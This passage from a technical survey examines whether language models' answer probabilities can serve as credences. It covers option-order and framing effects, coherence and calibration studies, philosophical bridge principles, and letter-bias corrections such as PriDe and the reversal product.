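The small models disagreed with most proposals, whether for or against an action. Averaging over dilemmas makes the US models look nearly consistent, but it hides large errors on individual dilemmas. When a father could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, the US models agreed in 40% of runs that he should rob it and in only 2% that he should not.

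Someone who thinks an action is permitted but not required can reject both "should" and "should not", which would bring the sum below 1 without inconsistency. Human coders read 198 of the responses and found only one that took this position. They also found that the forced choice exaggerates the instability. Of 102 responses counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those argued against it in the explanation that followed the choice.

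Reversing a question can also change its tone. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) used questions about social groups where the text gave too little information to answer, so "Unknown" was always correct. Some questions asked which person had a bad quality or did something harmful, and others were neutral or positive. On average over eight models, stereotyped bias in the chosen answers was about twice as large for the negative questions. The paired questions need not be exact complements, so the sum-to-one test does not apply, but under either framing the text gives too little information to choose either person. People also show framing effects of this sort.

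### Adding and removing options

Letter probabilities are relative to the options listed. Suppose that the contents w, x, y and z have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the researcher removes x. The other three share 0.7, and dividing by that total gives

$$P(w) = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.71, \qquad P(y) = P(z) = \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.14$$

The probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.71 without inconsistency because the choice is now among three options instead of four. The ratio between any two remaining options should stay the same, such as the 5 to 1 between w and y. Choice theorists call this condition the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It follows from the softmax formula if removing x leaves the other logits unchanged, but removing x can change all of them when the model takes the whole list as input.

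The condition should not apply when options overlap. If x and y were two phrasings of the same answer, removing x should shift its 0.3 to y and leave w at 0.5.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that when models answer questions from the World Values Survey, removing one option can change the ratio between the probabilities of the others. In its illustration, a model asked how important family is gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had little probability, changes these figures to 75% and 15%, so the ratio falls from 12 to 5. The probability of "very important" also falls, which could not happen if the model only redistributed the removed option's probability in proportion among the rest.

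Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the condition systematically. They asked Jev to classify texts, such as banking queries, and compared the correct label with the strongest wrong label, first as the only two options and then with a third added. They focused on 647 texts for which both labels had a probability of at least 0.05, and averaged over option orders so that position could not explain the result.

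With random variation removed, adding one option typically shifted the log odds between the two labels by 0.20 to 0.52. Even a label from an unrelated subject had a measurable effect, though it received at most 0.1% of the probability. When Rajput and colleagues listed the options in the prompt for Qwen3.5-4B and read the probability of each option's text, the shifts were 0.70 to 1.10. A shift of 0.70 changes odds of 5 to 1 to about 10 to 1 or 2.5 to 1, depending on its direction.

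When the extra option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer, Jev came close to the sensible exception. The correct label's probability fell only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640, and the two versions of the wrong answer split the rest, with about a third going to the paraphrase.

The distortion grows as the list gets longer. In Jev it reached about 1 in log-odds with 255 options, and unrelated additions tended to favour the wrong rival. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found a shift in the opposite direction in Laya, a small open model that scores all the options in one pass. They used lists of 2 to 35 options, where each longer list contained the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07. A single correction for the number of options would therefore not suit both models.

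Rajput and colleagues largely removed the dependence by asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. The probabilities from separate questions are also not guaranteed to sum to 1. In the study by Li and colleagues, the "yes" probabilities for the three labels summed on average to 1.14 for Jev and 0.71 for Qwen's next-token readout.

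### When no listed option is right

A model forced to choose from a list will favor one option even if all of them are wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct answer from lists of options and measured the probability that Jev and other decision models gave to the answer they chose. The average was 0.74 to 0.87 on questions about tool selection and European human rights cases. These probabilities could represent confidence that an option is better than the others listed, but they would be far too high as credences that it is correct.

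Adding "none of the above" lets a model reject the list, and it works when the wrong options are obviously wrong. The models chose it for 93–100% of lists filled with random options, but for only 7–37% of lists for the human rights cases that kept their original wrong options.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found a similar weakness in 28 general language models. On MMLU questions, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", making that the correct choice. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. When they replaced a wrong option instead, accuracy stayed close to the original, so the phrase itself was not the main obstacle.

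Most of these results concern chosen answers, but Tam and colleagues also recorded the token probability of the selected letter for gpt-4o-mini. It fell by only 0.03 on average when the right answer was removed from the list, so it gave little indication that the answer was missing.

### Hints and expressions of belief

A user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is testimony, which can be evidence. If the model then gives Sydney a higher probability, the change bears on the resilience of its credence, not on invariance. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 open models with false claims expressed in 19 ways. They recorded answers rather than probabilities, and counted a model as persuaded only if it answered "no" to the true fact and "yes" to the false one.

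Appeals to authority persuaded the models more often than most other expressions, and reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" did so less often. That difference is reasonable because the sources differ in reliability. But commands to remember the claim and a tone suited to a small child were also unusually persuasive, although neither gives a better reason to believe the claim.

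Rewording a prompt can also lead a model to answer a question the user did not ask. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, used prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The correct answer is always "Yes", whether or not X is true. They tested ten open models on 500 true and 500 false claims, with 18 expressions in place of "believe", and recorded only the chosen answers.

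With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points higher, and with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower. Changing the verb changes the proposition being asked about, so these differences do not directly violate invariance. But each prompt states the answer, so whether the claim is true should not affect accuracy.

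The models' written reasoning suggests why it did. In 43% of sampled responses, the model mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, these responses were correct only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. When Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to check the facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar expressions. Much of the original error therefore came from answering "Is X true?" instead of "Do I believe X?", so answers to two such prompts can differ because the model switched questions, even if its confidence about each question stayed the same.

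## The argument that answer probabilities are not credences

Even if answer probabilities were stable, we would have a reason to doubt that they are credences. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, such as "B" or "Yes", whereas credences attach to propositions. Connecting the two requires a *bridge principle*, a rule for inferring a model's credences from its output probabilities. Keeling and Street examine three candidates and reject them all. They then argue that any such rule has a further problem, because the probabilities differ between equivalent prompts.

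### From tokens to propositions

Keeling and Street work with yes/no questions. Suppose two models receive the prompt "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and give the next token these invented probabilities:

| Next token | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| "No" | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| "no" or "Never" | 0.03 | 0.01 |
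| "Probably" | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Anything else | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Let X be the proposition and s<sub>X</sub> the prompt that asks about it. The *simple* bridge principle equates the credence with the probability of one token:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

The first model's credence is then 0.55. But "Sure" and "Absolutely" affirm the proposition just as "Yes" does. If further training moved 0.30 of the probability from "Yes" to "Absolutely", the rule would put the model's credence at 0.25, although the model would affirm the proposition as often as before.

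The *additive* principle repairs this by summing over C<sub>Yes</sub>, the set of all tokens that mean the same as "Yes":

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

This gives 0.70. However, models also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as Keeling and Street's examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke". The affirmations and denials in the first column therefore sum to 0.85 instead of 1. Under the additive rule, any probability that shifts from "Yes" to "triangle" lowers the credence, though "triangle" has nothing to do with Canberra.

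The *normalised* principle leaves irrelevant tokens out by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials:

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

The first model's credence is now 0.70/0.85, or 0.82. Rescaling the probabilities of answer letters works the same way.

Keeling and Street object that this rule also ignores words such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". These words express an attitude to the proposition, which was the reason for counting "Yes" and "No". The rule gives the second model a credence of 0.14/0.17, or 0.82, the same as the first model's, although the second would answer "Probably" in 78% of runs and the first in only 8%.

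To include "Probably", the rule would have to assign the word a number. If the word stands for a credence of 0.75, a weighted average over the second model's relevant answers is

$$\frac{0.14 + 0.75 \times 0.78}{0.14 + 0.03 + 0.78} \approx 0.76$$

If it stands for 0.6, the result is 0.64. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to make this choice, because the probability of a word and the confidence that the word expresses are on separate scales.

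This objection is weaker for multiple-choice letters. No letter means "probably B", and someone who thinks B is probably right still answers B. When the letters hold nearly all the probability, normalising over them discards little. But they can hold much less, as they did for 17 of the small models Khatun and Brown tested.

### The invariance argument

A better list of affirmative tokens would not remove the next difficulty. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can yield different output probabilities. Their argument can be laid out in steps:

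1. A model that has a credence in a proposition has only one credence in it at a time.
2. Several prompts ask about the same proposition and supply the same information about it.
3. The model's probability of affirming the proposition differs between these prompts.
4. There is no non-arbitrary reason to favour one of these prompts over the others.
5. Therefore, no rule that equates the credence with the output probability under a single prompt is justified.

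Reordered option lists fit the second premise especially well because they contain the same sentences. The third premise is empirical, and the argument would matter little if the differences were tiny, but some are large. In the question about radiators, moving one option away from A cut Phi-3-mini's probability for it from 0.56 to almost nothing.

The fourth premise is the easiest to contest. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is less arbitrary than others. Perhaps training also favours one prompt. It may well favour some formats, since a model has seen certain layouts far more often than others, but it is much harder to see how it could favour one order of Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Another suggestion is to use the prompt whose probabilities best match how often the answers are right, but several prompts can match equally well.

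A researcher could also combine the results of many prompts instead of looking for a favoured one. Keeling and Street think a variant of repeated sampling that does this might solve the problem, but they would want an independent reason to expect the combined number to track a credence. Repeated sampling with a single prompt doesn't help, because the share of samples giving each answer follows the output probabilities and so changes with the prompt too.

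The conclusion is about a way of measuring credences. To show that the model has no credence, the argument would need the further premise that a model with a credence would give the same output probability under every equivalent prompt. Keeling and Street don't claim this, and there is a counterexample. A model could have a constant credence of 0.9 that the answer is Canberra and a separate preference for the letter A. Its letter probabilities would then differ between lists while its credence stayed the same.

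Keeling and Street consider the evidence on whether models have credences inconclusive. Some models can navigate a simulated environment from text feedback and then describe it. Degrees of confidence about the environment might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers have also trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the probes do better than chance. The model's internal states therefore carry information about truth, but that information need not amount to belief, and even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

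### A definition based on assent

Hofweber and colleagues, in a version of their paper revised in November 2025, are more optimistic. They define a model's credence in p by its answers to the question "Is it the case that p?". Let as(p) be the total probability of all replies that assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) the total for all replies that dissent. Then

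$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

This has the same form as the normalised principle, but Hofweber and colleagues have a reason for leaving out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" and "it is doubtful". A speaker should say "I am certain" only if their credence is very high. A model can meet or break this standard, so its credence has to be determined separately from the way it qualifies its answers. On this view, "Probably" is a suitable answer for a model with a credence of 0.82 but not for one with a credence of 0.999.

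That is a fair answer to the objection about "probably", but it makes the credence of a model that usually hedges depend on the small share of probability left over. For the second model in the table, the ratio is based on only 0.17 of the probability.

The definition also makes option order irrelevant. "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" involves no list and no letters, so a shift between two orderings would show a fault in the letter readout without changing the defined credence. But Hofweber and colleagues fix one wording of the question without giving a reason to prefer "Is it the case that p?" to "Is it true that p?". If a model's answers to the two differ, a researcher who adopted the other wording would define a different credence, so premise 4 of the invariance argument still applies.

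The definition has other limits, which its authors state. It covers only *revealed* belief, meaning belief as shown in answers, and it fails for a model that can lie. It also presupposes that the model has beliefs, which Hofweber and colleagues doubt for some models.

Hofweber and colleagues base their doubt on the premise that a belief is defective if it is false. A person who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, but a person who only imagines it is not. For a model trained only to predict text, the standard for its internal states is instead how well they help it predict how the text continues. Even an inaccurate internal picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text well. They conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, even if the models' internal states represent the world.

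On their account, further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of the purpose of the internal states. They acknowledge that this argument is weakened by the fact that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth. The formula gives a number for either kind of model, but that number would be the strength of a belief only in a model with beliefs. This argument depends on the purpose of a model's internal states, so no measurement of order effects could settle it.

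### Incoherent probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues leave coherence out of their definition, so their formula does not require a model's assent to "not p" to equal its dissent from p. On this account, Qwen3.8-27B's "no" to both a statement and its denial would show that its credences are irrational, not that it has none. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar point about decision makers, who can truthfully hold beliefs that do not fully obey the laws of probability. Incoherence could still be evidence that a model lacks credences if the numbers fit together so badly that no single set of beliefs could plausibly explain them.

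Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and asked separately for the probabilities of A, B and various combinations. They then put the stated probabilities into sums that should equal zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not-}A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

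Sums with more plus signs than minus signs tended to be above zero, as they do for people. Larger models' sums were closer to zero than those of smaller models, but no model was fully coherent. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question at temperature 1, the answers also varied, most of all for probabilities in the middle of the scale.

One theory of human judgement explains both patterns without assuming incoherent beliefs. In the *Bayesian sampler*, a person has an underlying probability θ for an event, mentally draws N samples from it, and combines them with a prior expectation that pulls extreme answers towards the middle. If β is the strength of that prior, the average answer is

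$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not-A" and 0.5 for "A or B", which are coherent because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of zero. Each term with a plus sign adds an extra 0.1 to the sum and each term with a minus sign subtracts an extra 0.1, so the error depends on how many there are of each.

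Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that something similar happens in language models, although a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits their results about as well. The example still shows that incoherent answers can come from coherent underlying probabilities, in which case the stated number would be a distorted report of a credence.

Later studies show that the amount of incoherence depends heavily on how researchers ask for probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as a film's rating reaching 95%. They looked for violations of three rules: different descriptions of one event should get the same probability (invariance), the probabilities of all possible outcomes should sum to 1, and an event should be at least as probable as any event that implies it.

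When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro had violations in only 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate chats lack a persistent common representation, and that the models know the elementary rules. But the better result within a dialogue is weak evidence for a stable credence. If a model has already given a 0.6 chance of rain in the dialogue, it can calculate a 0.4 chance of no rain from that answer, whatever it would have answered in a new chat.

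Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, kept every question in a separate chat and tested seven current models. One item reports that three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and describes how reliable such sources are. The model has to estimate the chance of closure, the chance that a certain newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct values fit together by the law of total probability:

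$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the probability implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In this example, a direct answer of 0.40 against an implied 0.307 would give a gap of 0.41.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Part that persisted across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
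| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gaps are less than two percentage points. The last column comes from a subset of items that Potash asked in three wordings. It can exceed the average in the middle column because it is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Gemini's tended to stay away from zero, which suggests that its judgements conflict however the question is phrased. The estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons. Only those for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are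 clearly above zero.

These results make it hard to argue that language models in general are too incoherent to have credences. They are less informative about what a model believes before it reads the prompt. Potash's items describe invented cases and supply all the relevant evidence, so a model can answer many of them coherently by calculating correctly.

Coherence also concerns how probabilities change. Bayes' rule determines how far a credence should move on new evidence, given how probable that evidence was under each hypothesis. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence by measuring the *information processing gap*, the deviation from a Bayesian update. Some methods came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often gave better task results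 than exact Bayesian updates.

Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately, so correct calculations from them give poor results. This is a difficulty for the mentalist account, which says that credences help explain what a model does. If the heuristic succeeds where calculation from the model's own probabilities fails, the model may be using information that those probabilities leave out.

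Larger models seem to update more consistently with Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between this consistency and the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

Hofweber and colleagues note that a model trained on contradictory text may give clearly incoherent probabilities because it has learned that text well. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities largely tracked that amount. For models trained on ordinary internet text, nobody can yet say how much of the incoherence is a failure of rationality and how much is accurate learning.

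### Whether a calibrated number is enough

Many users of a model want to know how often it is right when it gives an answer a probability of 0.8, and for that they don't need to know whether it has beliefs. Its probabilities are *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are right, about 60% of those given 0.6 are right, and so on.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave this approach much of its early support. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model answered with one. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

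It also depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model that they had trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated until they raised the temperature to 2.5. In a question with two options, this would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.86:

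$$\frac{0.99^{1/2.5}}{0.99^{1/2.5} + 0.01^{1/2.5}} \approx 0.86$$

The adjustment doesn't change the network. We would choose 0.99 if we followed Keeling and Street's reason for using temperature 1, and 0.86 if we went by calibration. This kind of adjustment can make the number more useful without showing that either value is what the model believes.

Keeling and Street distinguish eliciting calibrated probabilities from measuring credences. Someone who only wants useful numbers can elicit them without asking whether they reflect credences. But many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and calibration is not enough for that, since a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

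A model can also remain calibrated while its individual probabilities change greatly. Suppose we pick one option in each of ten questions, and seven of the picked options are correct. The table gives invented probabilities for the picked options under three orderings of each question's options.

| Statements | First ordering | Second ordering | Third ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
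| 3 true | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 false | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 true | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 false | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 false | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the first ordering, all ten statements get 0.7 and seven are true, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Under the second, five statements get 0.8, of which four are true, and five get 0.6, of which three are true. These probabilities are also perfectly calibrated, but every one has changed by 0.1. Under the third ordering, the counts are the same as under the second, but eight of the ten statements have switched between 0.8 and 0.6.

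The *Brier score* is a stricter measure, but it doesn't show which ordering to trust. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The first ordering scores 0.21, and the other two score 0.20.

The practical reply works for averages over many questions but not for the probability of a particular answer. Suppose a company has a person check every statement with a probability below 0.7. Under either the second or the third ordering, that person checks five statements and finds two errors, so the company's overall costs are the same. But only one statement is in both sets of five. For anyone who relies on a single answer, whether a person checks it can depend on the order of the options.

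In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this gap directly. They evaluated ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models and four sets of open-ended factual questions. Besides calibration, they measured *robustness*, or how little the confidence changes when the prompt's instruction changes but the question stays the same. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence over the prompts that led to equivalent answers. The robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.

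They also measured *sensitivity*, which is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table shows results for five methods on PopQA, one of the question sets, averaged over the models. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Method | Calibration error | Robustness | Sensitivity |
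|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer's text | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| The same likelihood, rescaled to fit past accuracy | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence hardly changed when the instruction did, but it was far from actual accuracy, so stated confidence can be robust without being calibrated. The high robustness scores don't conflict with the large order effects in multiple-choice tests, because the changes to the instructions were mild, the study included no multiple-choice questions, and the score leaves out prompts that changed the answer's meaning.

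A high score can also be easy to get. Rescaling the text likelihood raised its robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 but cut its sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04, as we would expect if rescaling pushed all the values closer together. The probe in the last row had good robustness and the lowest calibration error of the five, but it estimates only whether the model is likely to answer the question correctly, so it would give the same confidence to "Canberra" and "Sydney".

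In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance that an answer to that question would be right. The calibration error was just 0.01, and the confidence was identical for all answers with the same meaning. It was also identical for right and wrong answers to the same question, so it could not be a credence in any one of them.

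## The view that a stable belief lies behind a removable letter bias

If equivalent prompts give different probabilities, no single prompt is enough to determine a model's credence. A researcher can instead compare several orderings of the same options, estimate how much each letter adds to an option's probability, and remove that contribution. If the remainder is the same in every ordering, it may be the model's credence. Zheng and colleagues take this approach and call the remainder the model's "true belief about the option content".

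### Separating the letter from the content

Their starting point is an assumption about how the observed probabilities arise. Let ordering I place option o at letter d. Then the probability of the letter is

$$P_I(d) = \frac{1}{Z_I}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d)\,P_{\text{content}}(o)$$

The first factor is the letter prior, and the second is the content probability, which is meant to be the belief. Z<sub>I</sub> makes the letters' probabilities sum to 1 in that ordering. In logits, the letter prior adds a fixed bonus to each letter, whatever option it labels.

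Using the formula requires assuming that neither the content probabilities nor the letter prior depends on the order of the options. The letter prior may still differ from one question to the next.

The letter prior also includes position bias, because A is always the first letter in the list. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't need to know which of the two biases is larger, a question on which the evidence conflicts. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reversed either the letters alone or the order of the lettered options. In 17 of 18 comparisons, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 changed more answers when the order was reversed than when the letters were, which suggests that position had a larger effect than the letter symbols.

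### One question in four orders

Suppose the options w, x, y and z have content probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the letters A to D have priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the ordering xyzw, w is at D and scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while x is at A and scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The four scores sum to 0.22, so w gets a probability of 0.05/0.22, or 0.227. The table shows all four rotations.

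| Ordering | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wxyz | 0.625 | 0.281 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| zwxy | 0.577 | 0.231 | 0.038 | 0.154 |
| yzwx | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| xyzw | 0.227 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.091 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.482 | 0.302 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Option w has the highest probability in the first three orderings and x has the highest in the last, so the answer changes even though the content probabilities stay the same.

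The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. It is 0.450 for w and 0.270, 0.090 and 0.090 for the other options. Dividing each by their total of 0.900 gives back the original content probabilities. This works because every option appears once at every letter, so each product contains the same factor, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, and the same four values of Z, which all cancel when we rescale. The arithmetic mean does not generally recover the content probabilities, though it comes close here, giving w 0.482 instead of 0.5.

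### How PriDe estimates the letter prior

Averaging every question over all rotations takes four queries for a four-option question. Zheng and colleagues' cheaper method, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), does this for only a few questions and reuses what it learns about the letters:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%. The method does not need the correct answers.
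2. Ask each sampled question in every rotation. For each letter, take the geometric mean of its probabilities over the rotations, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This is the question's letter prior.
3. Average these priors over the sample to get one shared prior.
4. Ask each remaining question once, in its original order. Divide each letter's probability by the shared prior, rescale, and choose the option with the highest result.

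In the example, the letter A has probabilities of 0.625, 0.154, 0.200 and 0.545 over the four rotations, with a geometric mean of 0.320. The means for B, C and D are 0.240, 0.160 and 0.080. Rescaling the four means to sum to 1 gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the letter prior we started with, because the effects of the contents cancel as those of the letters did before.

With a 5% sample, PriDe uses an average of 1.15 queries per four-option question. On MMLU, it reduced the spread of gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy across the answer letters from 5.5 to 2.8 points, while averaging every question over rotations of its options reduced it to 1.1. Across the 20 models, PriDe raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, and full averaging raised it by 4.9. A prior estimated from one group of subjects worked reasonably well on others, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy.

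The letter prior seems to reflect a real property of the model. Ok and colleagues raised accuracy by about 0.5 points by dividing answer probabilities by PriDe's prior, but accuracy fell by about 0.6 points when they assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters.

### Which average would be the credence

The difference would hardly matter if the two averages were 0.48 and 0.50, but they can be much further apart. In the question about radiators, Phi-3-mini's probability for "electrical" fell from 0.56 under the letter A to almost zero under B and C.

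The factorisation can reproduce these numbers, although they look contradictory. Suppose that, for this question, the letter prior is 200 times as high for A as for each other letter, and the content probabilities are 0.977 for "heat", 0.010 for "light" and 0.006 each for "solar" and "electrical". The formula then yields the observed figures in all three orderings where A labelled a wrong answer, and a probability of almost 1 for "heat" when it is under A. A stronger preference for A would also fit.

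On this reading, the model has a single, nearly certain belief about radiators and an enormous preference for the letter A. The geometric mean gives "heat" about 0.98. But the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in the four orderings is only

$$\frac{1.00 + 0.44 + 0.44 + 0.32}{4} = 0.55$$

The first number describes a model that knows the answer and the second a model that is quite unsure.

The arithmetic mean is the chance of getting "heat" if we pick a rotation at random and sample a letter at temperature 1, and this is true even if the factorisation is false. But this chance includes the effect of the letter A, which the correction was supposed to remove. The geometric mean removes that effect completely if the assumptions hold. If they don't, there is no reason to prefer the geometric mean, and it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Making one of the four probabilities of "electrical"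 ten times smaller would reduce their geometric mean by 44% before rescaling, even if that probability was already below 0.01.

Researchers use both averages. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested small models that chose the first letter about 95% of the time. It adds up each option's log-probabilities over the four rotations, which ranks the options as the geometric mean does, and states that this cancels the position prior exactly. That is true only if the prior stays the same when the options move. PriDe mixes the two averages, scoring the sampled questions by the arithmetic mean and the rest by dividing out the estimated prior. Even with a perfect estimate of the prior, w would get 0.48 if its question were in the sample and 0.50 otherwise.

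Performance doesn't settle the choice. *Bits or permutations?* compared the two averages on two small Qwen3 models with heavily compressed weights and found a difference in accuracy of at most 0.1 points. It also studied the calibration of the arithmetic mean, with the models at their normal precision:

| Model | Confidence, one ordering | Accuracy, one ordering | Confidence, mean of four | Accuracy, mean of four |
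|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.68 | 49% | 0.58 | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.91 | 67% | 0.80 | 71% |

Averaging brought confidence much closer to accuracy. But both models were already overconfident, so almost anything that made their probabilities less extreme, such as a higher temperature, would have helped.

### What the corrections change

If answers depended on option order mainly because of a shared letter bias, removing that bias should make most answers stable. Ok and colleagues tested this on their open-weight checkpoints by applying the prior from PriDe to every rotation.

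They compared it with a method from Wei and colleagues, the *reversal product*. The model answers a question in one order and then in the reverse order, and the method multiplies each option's two probabilities and chooses the option with the largest product. In Wei and colleagues' own tests on GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on six benchmarks when they reversed the options and left the letters in place.

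Reversing a list of four options swaps A with D and B with C, so each option gets the combined bias of the two letters it appears under. A preference that falls by the same ratio from each letter to the next cancels out, because A and D then have the same combined factor as B and C. A preference between the outer and inner letters does not cancel. In the example, A and D have a combined factor of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and B and C have 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so part of the bias remains.

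The following results are for benchmarks with at least three options per question. A wrong answer is stable if the model chooses it in every rotation.

| Correction | Accuracy range across letters (points) | Questions that stop flipping (%) | Questions that start flipping (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | – | – | – |
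| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 16.7 | 1.0 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe cuts the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answer from 16.7 to 9.6 points, but the flip rate hardly changes because almost as many questions start flipping as stop. The answers to flipping questions do become less concentrated on the letter with the highest prior, which received 34.9% of them before any correction and 22.8% afterwards.

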